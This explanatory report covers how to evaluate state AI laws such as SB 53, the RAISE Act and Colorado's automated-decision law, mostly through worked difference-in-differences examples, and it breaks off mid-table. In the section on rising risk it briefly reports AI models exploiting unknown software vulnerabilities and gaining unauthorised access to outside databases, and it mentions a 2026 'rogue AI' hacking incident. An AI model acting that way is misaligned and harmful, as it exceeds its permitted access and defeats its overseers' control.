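# Designing state AI laws so that their effects on risk can be evaluated

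## State AI laws and what it means for one to work

States write most American AI law because Congress has passed no general AI statute. Their laws cover companies that train the largest models, software that screens job or loan applicants, chatbots, and fake videos of political candidates. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 AI bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, when every state had at least one.

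Evaluating a state AI law means working out how much of what happened after it took effect happened because of it. Suppose a law has been in force for two years, and a legislator whose committee must renew, tighten or drop it wants to know whether it reduced harm. The agency in charge can probably supply some numbers, such as how many companies filed the required documents and how many complaints came in. Those numbers cover the two years with the law, but the answer also depends on what would have happened in the same state over the same period without it.

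### States as laboratories

The hope that states can settle such questions by trying different rules goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case about ice manufacturing. In 1925 Oklahoma had declared the manufacture of ice a public business and required a licence to enter it. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law, and the Court barred Oklahoma from enforcing it, according to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try out social and economic ideas "without risk to the rest of the country", as quoted in Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*.

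A laboratory needs more than an experiment, though. Someone has to measure the result and compare it with what happens when nobody applies the treatment. The opinion itself, in LSU Law Center's *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, has a nice example of the problem. Brandeis pointed to widespread dissatisfaction with Oklahoma's ice service before 1925 and to material improvement afterwards. A few pages earlier the same opinion notes that sales of manufactured ice had grown steadily since 1925. So perhaps the licences improved the service, or perhaps a growing industry would have improved it anyway. Oklahoma was apparently the first state to treat ice as a public utility, which left plenty of other states to compare it with, and Brandeis made no such comparison at that point. (Brandeis didn't need one. The legal question was whether the legislature's belief in its remedy was reasonable,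 and the dissent disclaims any right to weigh conflicting evidence. A legislature deciding whether to keep its law has to weigh it.)

### The laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, which are companies that train general-purpose AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. All three states require developers to report serious AI events that the laws define as critical safety incidents. Colorado regulates software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Utah's act and most election-deepfake laws require disclosure when people are talking to a machine or looking at a fabricated image.

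| Law | Main duty | Who it binds | Start date, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers; the framework duty binds only large ones | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Nearly the same duties, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement to the state | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027 |
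| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell people when an automated tool is in use; explain adverse decisions within 30 days; offer human review | Developers and users of tools that materially influence important decisions about individuals | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
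| Utah AI Policy Act (SB 149) | Disclose the use of AI when a consumer clearly asks, or in high-risk interactions | Businesses that deal with consumers through AI | In force since 1 May 2024; narrower since 2025 |
| Election-deepfake laws, at least 30 states | Usually, label AI-generated election material; a few states ban it | People who use AI to make or alter election communications | Different dates, from 2019 on |

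The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template that began with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's first version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moves the effective date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three to require audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a de facto national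 standard, since developers will run the same models in every state. That would make it harder to compare states that have the rule with states that don't.

Colorado's duties come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which repealed a broader 2024 act that had never taken effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay it.

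The number of states with election-deepfake laws depends on who is counting and when. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* listed 28 in January 2026. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 30 by 13 May, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. The dates in WashU Law's *Political Media* range from March 2024 for Oregon and April 2024 for New York to July 2025 for South Dakota and August 2025 for North Dakota. When 20 states had such laws, the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 18 required disclosure, while Texas and Minnesota had outright bans.

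Of all these laws, only Utah's and the older election-deepfake statutes are at least two years old. In 2025 Utah's legislature cut back the law's disclosure duty and exempted routine software, and enforcement has been limited, according to a survey of state AI laws by the law firm Cooley (2026). An evaluation of the law's first two years would therefore average a broader law with a narrower one. California's laws may also change while they are being evaluated. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification of AI developers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). The White House wants Congress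 to displace some of these laws.

### From the statute to the harm

The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same place and period without the law, and the law's effect is the difference between what did happen and the counterfactual. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so an evaluator has to estimate it, usually with data from somewhere else. A treated state is one where the law is in force. A comparison state is one without the law that the evaluator uses to estimate the treated state's counterfactual. A state can be a treated state for one law and a comparison state for another. From January 2027, Colorado will be a treated state for automated decisions, but in principle it could serve as a comparison state for the frontier laws, because it has none.

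A statute reduces harm only if the people it covers comply, their compliance changes what somebody does in practice, and that change makes harms fewer or milder. Evaluators call the steps between the legal text and the harm "intermediate outcomes," and a good evaluation measures them as well as the harm.

A chatbot disclosure duty is a good example, partly because it is so common. In early 2026, legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 chatbot bills, and according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, most would require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI system. Suppose a state imposes this duty on any business that uses a chatbot to answer questions about health, law or money. The aim is to prevent people from mistaking the chatbot's answer for a professional's, acting on it and being harmed as a result.

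An evaluation starts with the law's text, which determines how many conversations the duty covers. Utah's narrower rule requires a business to disclose only if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request or the interaction is high-risk, so an evaluator would want to know what share of real conversations qualifies. If only 2% do, the law cannot do much even if every business complies.

To measure compliance, researchers could pose as customers, hold a few hundred scripted conversations with a random sample of businesses, and record whether the notice appears. They would do this before and after the law takes effect, both in the state with the law and in a comparison state. Some businesses disclosed before the law required it, so their notices shouldn't be counted as an effect of the law.

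Changes in practice are harder to measure. A short survey straight after the conversation could find out whether users read the notice. Some businesses keep logs of transfers to staff, which would help show whether users then did anything differently, such as asking for a human or checking the answer elsewhere. The businesses might change too. A clinic that has to announce its chatbot may stop letting it answer medication questions, and that could matter more than the notice.

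The chain ends with the harms: money lost on bad advice, treatment that came too late, and complaints that investigators upheld. An evaluator would want to know how many occur per thousand conversations and how severe they are.

Some made-up figures show how quickly an effect can shrink from one step to the next. Suppose 30% of businesses disclosed before the law and 80% do afterwards, so the law brought the notice to an extra 50% of conversations. Half of the users who see a notice read it. Among readers who would otherwise have come to harm, a quarter check with a human and avoid it. The law then prevents 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 of the harms, or about 6%. Each step works reasonably well, but the total effect may be too small for a study of complaints to detect. Data on harms alone also may not show which step failed. If harms don't fall, the legislator will want to know whether businesses ignored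 the duty or users ignored the notice, because enforcement would fix only the first problem.

A notice could also leave users worse off if it discourages them from using a chatbot whose advice was sound and they have no other adviser. Compliance figures would not show that harm.

### Paperwork and risk

Finding out whether a law produced documents is much easier than finding out whether it made anyone safer. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company can comply fully by promising little, while a more ambitious one is in breach if it misses a single commitment. The compliance rate therefore doesn't show whether any model became less dangerous.

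Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 only makes companies disclose their intentions, whereas addressing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

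Illinois's audits address the second complaint. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe whether the developer substantially complied and to assess its internal controls. That would give evaluators a decent measure of one link. The audits would do little to address the first complaint, since a developer can pass an audit against a weak framework.

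SB 53's supporters can fairly reply that the law is meant to produce information. In its findings, the legislature states that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma behind the law: AI moves so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late rules leave people exposed. On this account, SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

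If so, the test for SB 53 is whether officials learned something from the documents that they would not otherwise have known, and whether anyone decided differently as a result. The test is complicated by the legislature's finding that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. The law can be credited only with what it added, which would be frameworks from developers that lagged behind, details missing from the voluntary frameworks, and commitments that companies would otherwise have quietly dropped.

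For the frontier laws, the last link may never yield usable numbers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. With luck, California will have no such incidents before or after the law, in which case the count can't show whether the law reduced risk. Evaluators will have to rely on intermediate outcomes and on smaller incidents, which the law may not cover. For example, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53, so a company could have complied fully that year even though something went badly wrong.

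### Why before and after is not enough

The obvious way to answer the legislator is to compare harm in the year before the law with harm in its second year. The trouble is that this comparison adds two things together:

change from before to after = (harm after the law − counterfactual harm) + (counterfactual harm − harm before the law)

The first bracket is the effect of the law. The second is everything else that changed in the meantime, and a lot changes in AI in two years.

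In another invented example, a state records 100 chatbot incidents in the year before its law and 300 in the law's second year. Chatbot use has quadrupled, and without the law there would have been 400 incidents. The first bracket is 300 − 400 = −100, and the second is 400 − 100 = +300. The law prevented a quarter of the incidents that would otherwise have happened, but a before-and-after comparison shows only an increase of 200, which makes the law look like a failure.

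Dividing by use corrects for growth in use but not for changes in the models. If the state had one million conversations in the first period and four million in the second, the rate fell from 100 per million to 75, a drop of a quarter. That drop equals the law's effect only if the risk of each conversation would otherwise have stayed constant, as the example assumes. But developers replace their models every few months, and the new ones behave differently. If better models had cut the rate to 75 per million in every state, with or without a law, the treated state's figures would be identical even though its law had done nothing. Nobody can tell from that state's records alone which of the two happened.

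The underlying risk from the most capable systems is probably rising. Ziosi reports that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which had previously been only hypothetical risks. Such incidents are likely to become more frequent and more serious as capabilities improve. California could therefore see more of them each year even if SB 53 is working, and anyone judging the law by the number of incidents alone would wrongly blame it for the increase.

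Other distortions also affect evaluations of older kinds of legislation. Lawmakers often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever they do. Companies prepare before a law takes effect, so the "before" period already includes some of the effect. Illinois developers, for example, will have had almost eighteen months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty. Election deepfakes follow the election calendar, so a law that takes effect the summer after a big campaign will seem effective by the end of the year even if it has no effect.

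A comparison state helps because, over the same years, it has the same new models on sale and roughly the same growth in use. If chatbot incidents rose from 100 to 400 there and from 100 to 300 in the state with the law, the difference of 100 is a first estimate of how many incidents the law prevented. This estimate will be too low if businesses in the comparison state also added the notice, which is quite likely when one company runs the same chatbot in both states.

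## Comparing states over time with difference-in-differences

Two states rarely start with the same number of incidents, so an evaluator compares how much the number changed in each. Difference-in-differences is the change in an outcome in the treated state minus the change over the same period in the comparison state. For example, if one state adopts an AI law and its neighbour doesn't, the evaluator subtracts the neighbour's change in reports of harm per 100,000 people from the first state's change.

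| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| State without it | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Gap between them | 2 | −2 | −4 |

Reports rose by half in the state with the law, but next door they doubled. Had the treated state also seen a rise of 10, it would have reached 22. It reached 18, so the estimated effect is 6 − 10 = −4 reports per 100,000 people. In general:

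estimated effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Comparing the two states only after the law would give 18 − 20 = −2, which ignores that the treated state started out 2 higher. Subtracting twice removes anything that keeps one state permanently higher, such as an easy-to-find complaints office, and anything that affects both states equally, such as a new model that goes on sale everywhere.

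### Parallel trends

Nobody observed the treated state without its law, so the 22 is an assumption. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike on average, but legislators don't pass laws at random. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in their guide for practitioners, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, that parallel trends may not hold when policymakers choose who gets the treatment.

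The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in counts or percentages. Suppose reports went from 20 to 30 in a treated state and from 10 to 18 in a comparison state. If both states would have gained the same number of reports without the law, the treated state would have reached 28, so the law added 2. If both would have grown by the same percentage, the treated state would have reached 36, so the law prevented 6. An evaluator can't tell from these four numbers which assumption is right. Because AI use is growing fast from different starting levels, the evaluator has to argue for one of them, preferably before seeing the results.

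The estimated effect of a law can also depend on whether a study weights places equally or by population. Baker and colleagues show this with the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which 22 states extended to more adults in 2014 and others extended later or not at all. When they count every county equally, they find that expansion raised adult deaths in 2014 by 0.1 per 100,000. When they weight counties by population, they find that it lowered deaths by 2.6 per 100,000. Both estimates are valid, but the first describes the average county and the second the average adult. California is only one of the 22 states in the 2014 group but has 27.7% of the group's adults. A population-weighted study of the frontier AI laws would likewise mostly measure the effect in California.

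### The regression and the event study

With more states and more years, evaluators usually get the estimate from a regression:

outcome(s, t) = state effect(s) + period effect(t) + β × law(s, t) + error(s, t)

Here s is the state, t is the period, and law(s, t) is 1 when state s has the law in force in period t and 0 otherwise. The state effect captures constant differences between states, and the period effect captures shocks that all states share. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression because it includes both effects. In the invented case, the state effects are 12 and 10, the period effect is 0 before and 10 after, and β is −4, since 12 + 10 − 4 = 18. With two groups and two periods, β always equals the difference-in-differences estimate calculated from the four averages.

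But a single β doesn't show how the effect changes over time. An event study estimates the gap between the groups in each period, relative to the gap in the last period before the law. Here is a longer invented history for the same two states.

| Years since the law started | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 7 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 23 |
| State without it | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 27 |
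| Gap | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Event-study estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 (baseline) | −4 | −6 |

The estimated effect grows from 4 to 6 after the law. The estimates from before the law serve as a placebo test, because a law can't reduce harm before anyone knows about it. If those estimates had moved away from zero, harm would already have been trending differently across the states.

The single-coefficient regression gives −5 here, the average of −4 and −6, but this match depends on the earlier years being flat. The regression measures change from the average of all the earlier years, while the event study measures it from the last of those years. These baselines differ in the Medicaid data, where Baker and colleagues get an average effect of −0.70 deaths per 100,000 from the event study and −2.53 from the single coefficient.

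### What a flat pre-period shows

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that two states would have kept moving together without the law. A steady gap between them before the law shows that they moved together then, but no test of earlier years can confirm that they would have continued to. If a big insurer in one state moves its customers to a chatbot in the month the law starts, the states will diverge even if the law has no effect, and no one could predict this from the earlier data.

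Noisy data can also make a pre-period look flat by chance. Baker and colleagues conclude that the estimates in the Medicaid event study are too imprecise to show whether parallel trends holds. None of the pre-expansion estimates differs significantly from zero, which researchers often take as a sign that it does. But those estimates average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, which is larger than all but one of the estimated effects after expansion, so someone else could take the same chart as proof that the design fails.

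The econometrician Jonathan Roth showed that going ahead only when a weak test finds no difference in trends before the law can make the bias worse. Suppose reports of harm were already rising faster in the treated state than in the neighboring state, by 1 report a year. The test would miss this only if chance hid the difference, for instance because the treated state had unusually few reports in the last year before the law. Every later estimate uses that year as its baseline, so the low count makes the later increase in harm look larger than it was. This error adds to the bias from the difference in trends.

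Baker and colleagues describe a proposal by Alyssa Bilinski and Laura Hatfield to check whether the earlier data can rule out a drift large enough to explain the whole result. For the invented law, that would be a drift of 4 reports in a year. If the data can't rule out that drift, a flat-looking chart is only weak evidence against it.

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth replace the assumption of exactly parallel trends with a limit on how far the trends can diverge. The evaluator picks a maximum violation, perhaps the largest year-to-year movement in the gap before the law, and reports the range of effects consistent with it. If the gap between the invented states had never moved by more than 3 in a year, the first-year effect would lie between −7 and −1, so the law would still look helpful. With a limit of 5, the range is −9 to +1, and the data no longer show whether the law helped. The conclusion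 that the law helped therefore holds for violations of up to 4, and readers can judge whether a violation that large is plausible. The range widens in later years because the gap has had longer to drift.

In the Medicaid study, the largest movement before expansion was about 4 deaths per 100,000. Allowing for a violation of parallel trends of that size turns the 2014 estimate of −2.6 into a range from −6.6 to 1.4. Adding statistical uncertainty widens the range to −11.1 to 5.1. That data set covers more than two thousand counties, and most state AI laws will have much less data.

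### Anticipation, bad years and other laws

The method also assumes that nobody responds to a law before it starts. Suppose businesses in the invented state began to comply as soon as the governor signed, and this cut the "before" figure from 14 to 12. Without the law the state would have gone from 14 to 24, so the law prevented 6 reports. The estimate is still −4, which is too small by 2 because early compliance lowered the baseline.

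The usual remedy for anticipation is to treat the signing or announcement as the start, which requires assuming parallel trends over a longer period. The right date can also be unclear. For New York's frontier law, evaluators could justify using the first signing, the signing of the amendments or the start of the duties, and the first and last are a year apart. An event study might show a dip just before the official start, but a dip caused by anticipation looks the same as one caused by diverging trends between states. Evaluators need other evidence to distinguish the two, such as the dates on which companies changed their products.

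Difference-in-differences can also mislead when legislators act on a recent rise in harm. If they act because their state has always had more harm than others, the constant difference cancels out. But suppose the treated state's usual level was 10 reports and it stood at 12 only because of an unlucky year. Without the law, it would have reached 20 rather than 22, so the law prevented 2 reports rather than 4. If the extra 2 came from something lasting, such as a new industry moving in, the state would have reached 22 and the estimate of −4 is right. If harm there was accelerating, the state would have passed 22 and the law prevented more than 4 reports. An evaluator should therefore find out why the legislature acted. Committee hearings and press coverage can be more useful for this than another statistical test.

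A legislature that regulates chatbots may also toughen its general consumer law in the same session. If both changes start together, the regression can't separate them, and −4 is their combined effect. If another state toughened its consumer law but left chatbots alone, using it as the comparison would solve the problem. Otherwise the evaluator can use a second outcome that only the consumer law affects, such as complaints about human advisers. If these fell by 1 relative to the neighbouring state, subtracting that leaves −3 for the chatbot law. Economists call this a triple difference. It relies on the strong assumption that the consumer law affects complaints about chatbots and about humans equally.

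Evaluators often adjust for such differences with control variables, but controlling for something the law itself changes can remove part of the law's effect from the estimate. If a disclosure notice discourages some people from using a chatbot, an evaluator who controls for chatbot use will miss the harms that the notice prevented that way. Characteristics measured before the law, such as income or broadband access, are safer controls. In the unweighted Medicaid comparison, the estimate is 0.12 without controls, −2.35 when controlling for counties' characteristics in 2013, and −0.49 when controlling for the same characteristics as they changed over time.

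### When states adopt at different dates

States rarely start the same kind of law on the same day. With this staggered adoption, each new start date can serve as another small experiment. For years, researchers put all the dates into the regression above and reported β. In the textbook case with two periods, this works even if the law affects some places more than others. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) explains that it is not guaranteed to work when there are several periods and several start dates.

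The failure can be drastic, as in this invented example with two states. State E (early) starts its law in period 2, and state L (late) starts its law in period 3. Without a law, the outcome would be 10 in both states in every period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State E | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| State L | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The law lowered the outcome in every period it was in force, by 1 and then 3 in state E and by 1 in state L. The average effect is −5/3, but the two-way fixed effects estimate is exactly 0.

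Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. Here there are two, and each gets a weight of one half:

E against L, periods 1 to 2: (9 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −1

L against E, periods 2 to 3: (9 − 10) − (7 − 9) = +1

The E-against-L comparison is sound because L had no law yet. In the L-against-E comparison, E is the comparison state even though its law is already in force. E's outcome fell by 2 between periods 2 and 3 because its law was working better. The regression counts that fall as what would have happened in L without a law, so L's fall of 1 looks like a rise of 1.

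The same zero comes out of the formula for the regression's weights on individual effects. The weight on a state with the law in some period is proportional to 1 minus the value that the state and period averages predict for the law variable. State E has the law in two periods out of three, and in period 3 both states have it, so the prediction for E in period 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. That is more than 1, which makes the weight negative. After scaling, the weights are 1 for E in period 2, −1/2 for E in period 3, and 1/2 for L in period 3:

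1 × (−1) + (−1/2) × (−3) + 1/2 × (−1) = 0

Because of the minus sign, the more harm the law prevented in state E in period 3, the worse it looks. (Goodman-Bacon's weights on the comparisons are always positive. The negative weights that other econometricians write about apply to the effects inside those comparisons.)

The trouble arises because the effect changes over time. If E's outcomes had been 10, 9, 9, both comparisons would give −1, and so would the regression. In their survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) note that effects can differ between states without causing negative weights, provided each state's effect stays constant. They also think constant effects are often implausible. Constant effects look especially implausible for AI laws, since agencies need time to start enforcing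 them, companies learn what the rules require, and Illinois's audits begin a year after its other duties.

A fading effect distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If the law cuts the outcome by 3 in its first period and by only 1 in its second, E's outcomes are 10, 7, 9 and L's are 10, 10, 7. The regression gives −4, which is larger than the law's effect in either state in any period.

Including a state that never adopts the law improves the estimate. Adding a state N with outcomes 10, 10, 10 to the original example moves the estimate from 0 to −1. This is still smaller in magnitude than the true average effect of −5/3, because E in period 3, where the law had its largest effect, now has zero weight. The comparison of L with already-treated E has only one-sixth of the total weight.

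*Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applies Goodman-Bacon's decomposition to state minimum wages. Comparisons with already-treated states received about 20% of the weight and had an average estimate of −0.006. Clean comparisons with untreated states received 57% of the weight and had an average estimate of +0.006, so the pooled estimate combined results with opposite signs.

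Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 staggered-adoption analyses from 116 economics papers, with AI agents doing most of the replication. Switching from two-way fixed effects to a newer method changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method. Much of that was noise, and Hull estimates that two-way fixed effects produces a statistically significant result with the wrong sign only 0.7% to 2.4% of the time. But Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to 355 analyses from 40 business papers and found sign changes in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. Sign changes were more common in designs where every unit eventually got the treatment.

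So the old regression is often roughly right. Hull's reassurance may not apply to early studies of AI laws, though, because both reviews excluded estimates that depended on few clusters, such as a handful of states.

### Estimators that avoid already-treated states

The newer estimators all keep already-treated states out of the comparison group. They differ in which of the remaining data they use, and therefore in how strong their assumptions are, but all of them require some form of parallel trends.

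*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) describes a method in which the evaluator groups states by when their laws began. For each group and each later period, the evaluator takes the group's change since the last period before its law and subtracts the change over the same time in states that still have no law. The result is a group-time average treatment effect, which is the average effect of the law on one group in one period, such as the effect in 2028 on states whose laws began in 2026. The evaluator then averages these effects using explicitly chosen weights, rather than weights determined by a regression.

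With states E, L and N, the steps are:

- For E in period 2, the comparison states are L and N. E fell by 1 and they didn't change, so the effect is −1.
- For E in period 3, only N is left. E has fallen by 3 since period 1 and N hasn't changed, so the effect is −3.
- For L in period 3, N is again the comparison state, and the effect is −1.

The plain average is −5/3, which weights every state-period with a law equally. Averaging by time since the law started gives −1 for the first period and −3 for the second. The mean of those two is −2, which weights each period since the law started equally. Both summaries are correct, so a report should state which one it uses.

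Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed that when states' laws start at different dates and their effects develop differently, an ordinary event study can mix effects from one year into its estimate for another, including the years before the law. The placebo test is then unreliable too. Their method estimates separate event-study coefficients for each group of states with the same start date, then averages them. Baker and colleagues show that it produces the same group-time effects as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method when never-treated states are the comparison group. It is a good choice for someone who wants to stay within a regression and mainly cares about how the effect changes over time.

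De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille wanted a method for treatments that don't simply start and stay in place. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), they report that fewer than 10% of the *American Economic Review* papers they surveyed that used two-way fixed effects had staggered adoption. Their original estimator compares states that change their policy with states that don't, at the time of the change. In the example, it gives −1, the average of the two first-period effects, and leaves out E's later effect of −3. It can handle laws that end, but it assumes that last year's law doesn't affect this year's outcome. That assumption is doubtful if a company would keep its compliance system after repeal.

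Their later paper, *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020), allows past policy to affect current outcomes. A state like Utah, which adopted a law and then narrowed it, started with no law, so it never has less regulation than it started with. Both this paper's method and Callaway and Sant'Anna's would count it as treated from the date the law first took effect, and so estimate the combined effect of the law and its narrowing. But a state that already had the law when the data begin and later repealed it ends up with less regulation than it started with. The two methods are not equivalent in that case, and the later paper's is the appropriate one.

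Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess use a different method, called imputation. They fit the state and period effects using only observations without a law, use them to predict what each treated state's outcome would have been without the law, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. In the example, the six outcomes without a law are all 10, so every prediction is 10. The estimated effects are −1, −3 and −1, which again average −5/3.

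Imputation tends to be more precise than Callaway and Sant'Anna's group-time method because it uses every year before the law as a baseline. Hull found that imputation's standard errors were on average 9% larger than those of two-way fixed effects, compared with 40% larger for the group-time method. But imputation requires parallel trends in all the years before the law as well as after it, while the group-time method requires them only from the last year before the law onward. An evaluator who sees the states drifting apart in the distant past, but not recently, should therefore prefer the group-time method.

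The comparison group can be limited to states that never adopt the law, or it can also include states that adopt later. Never-treated states stay the same group throughout, but there may be few of them, and they may be unlike the adopters. Four of the 22 states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 are in the South, compared with seven of the ten that hadn't expanded it by 2024. Later adopters may be more similar, and including them adds data. But if they adopted because harm was rising, they are bad comparisons in the years just before they acted. For Medicaid, Baker and colleagues prefer to use all states that haven't yet expanded, and recommend dropping any group that seems to have timed its adoption in response to its outcomes.

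When an older study used a single coefficient, Goodman-Bacon's decomposition shows how much weight fell on comparisons with already-treated states. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point out that it doesn't show whether any effect got a negative weight. In the example with state N, a sixth of the weight falls on a comparison with an already-treated state, yet no effect has a negative weight. Re-estimating with one of the newer methods is the better check, and if the answers differ much, the evaluator should find out which states and years account for the difference.

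### When no untreated state is left

If state N is removed again, both remaining states have the law in period 3, and no method in this family can estimate what would have happened without it. The group-time method can still estimate E's effect of −1 in period 2, but not its effect of −3 in period 3 or any effect for L. Imputation also fails in period 3, because no state without the law is observed then. Baker and colleagues advise discarding the data from the date the last group adopts onward and using that group as the untreated comparison until then.

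The old regression would still produce an estimate for all three periods, the 0 in this example, and that is perhaps its greatest danger. In the plain-language guide *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*, Goodman-Bacon (2019) warns that insisting on clean comparisons shortens the follow-up and leaves nothing to compare the last adopters with. Evaluators therefore learn most about the short run, and their long-run evidence comes from the earliest adopters, which may be unusual states. The Medicaid study ends in 2019, so the states that expanded that year contribute only to the estimate for the first year.

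For AI laws, the window for comparing states can be very short. In a study limited to California, New York and Illinois, the last two could serve as comparison states for California only during 2026, and New York's governor had signed the first version of that state's law before 2026 began. Adding states with no frontier AI law extends the window until every state is covered by one. If a federal statute imposed the same duties everywhere from 1 January 2028, evaluators would have two years of clean comparisons for California's law, one year each for New York's and Illinois's, and none for the Illinois audits, which start that day.

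## How much evidence a few states and rare events can give

In 2026 California is the only state with a frontier AI law in force, so a study of that year would compare one treated state with the others. Even with ideal comparison states, one state's numbers can change by chance, so an evaluator needs to know how large such changes usually are.

More data from California doesn't solve this. With records of ten million chatbot conversations instead of ten thousand, an evaluator would know California's incident rate almost exactly. But the rate also depends on whatever else happened in California that year, such as a big company switching to a new model, and that affects all ten million conversations at once. To learn how much a state's rate varies without a law, the evaluator has to look at other states or other years. There are only 50 states, and the next few years will be the first with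 decent data on AI harm.

### Testing the method on imaginary laws

An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested whether the usual calculation meets this standard. They took survey data on women's wages in the 50 states from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states and a start year at random, and estimated the effect of a law that didn't exist. They repeated this hundreds of times. They should have found a significant effect in about 5% of the runs, but they found one in 67.5% when the regression counted each woman as a separate piece of evidence, and in about 44% when they first averaged the data by state and year.

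The main reason is that a state's wages stay high or low for several years. The regression treats 21 years from one state as 21 independent observations, though many of them repeat the same information. If a state's wages happen to rise soon after its imaginary law begins, each later year looks like more evidence that the law raised wages. When the researchers switched the laws on and off at random from year to year, the false positive rate fell to 5%, but real laws mostly stay in force. AI incidents probably persist too, since a popular product with a fault keeps causing trouble until somebody fixes it.

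The standard remedy is to cluster by state, which means calculating the uncertainty in a way that allows all of a state's years to be related to each other. This reduced the false positive rate to 6.3% with 50 states, but the rate was 8% with ten states and 11.5% with six. Another remedy is to average each state's data over the years before the law and over the years after, which leaves one change per state. This kept the false positive rate at 5.3% even with ten states, but it made real effects hard to detect. When the researchers added a 2% wage rise to the data, this method detected it 16% of the time with 50 states. With ten states it detected the rise 6.5% of the time, barely above the false positive rate.

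### When one to five states have the law

In those simulations half of the states had the law. Clustering fails much worse when only a few states have it, however many comparison states there are. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that had no effect, with one to five treated units and 100 comparison units. They applied the kind of 5% test that clustering amounts to when all the laws start at the same time.

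| Treated units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
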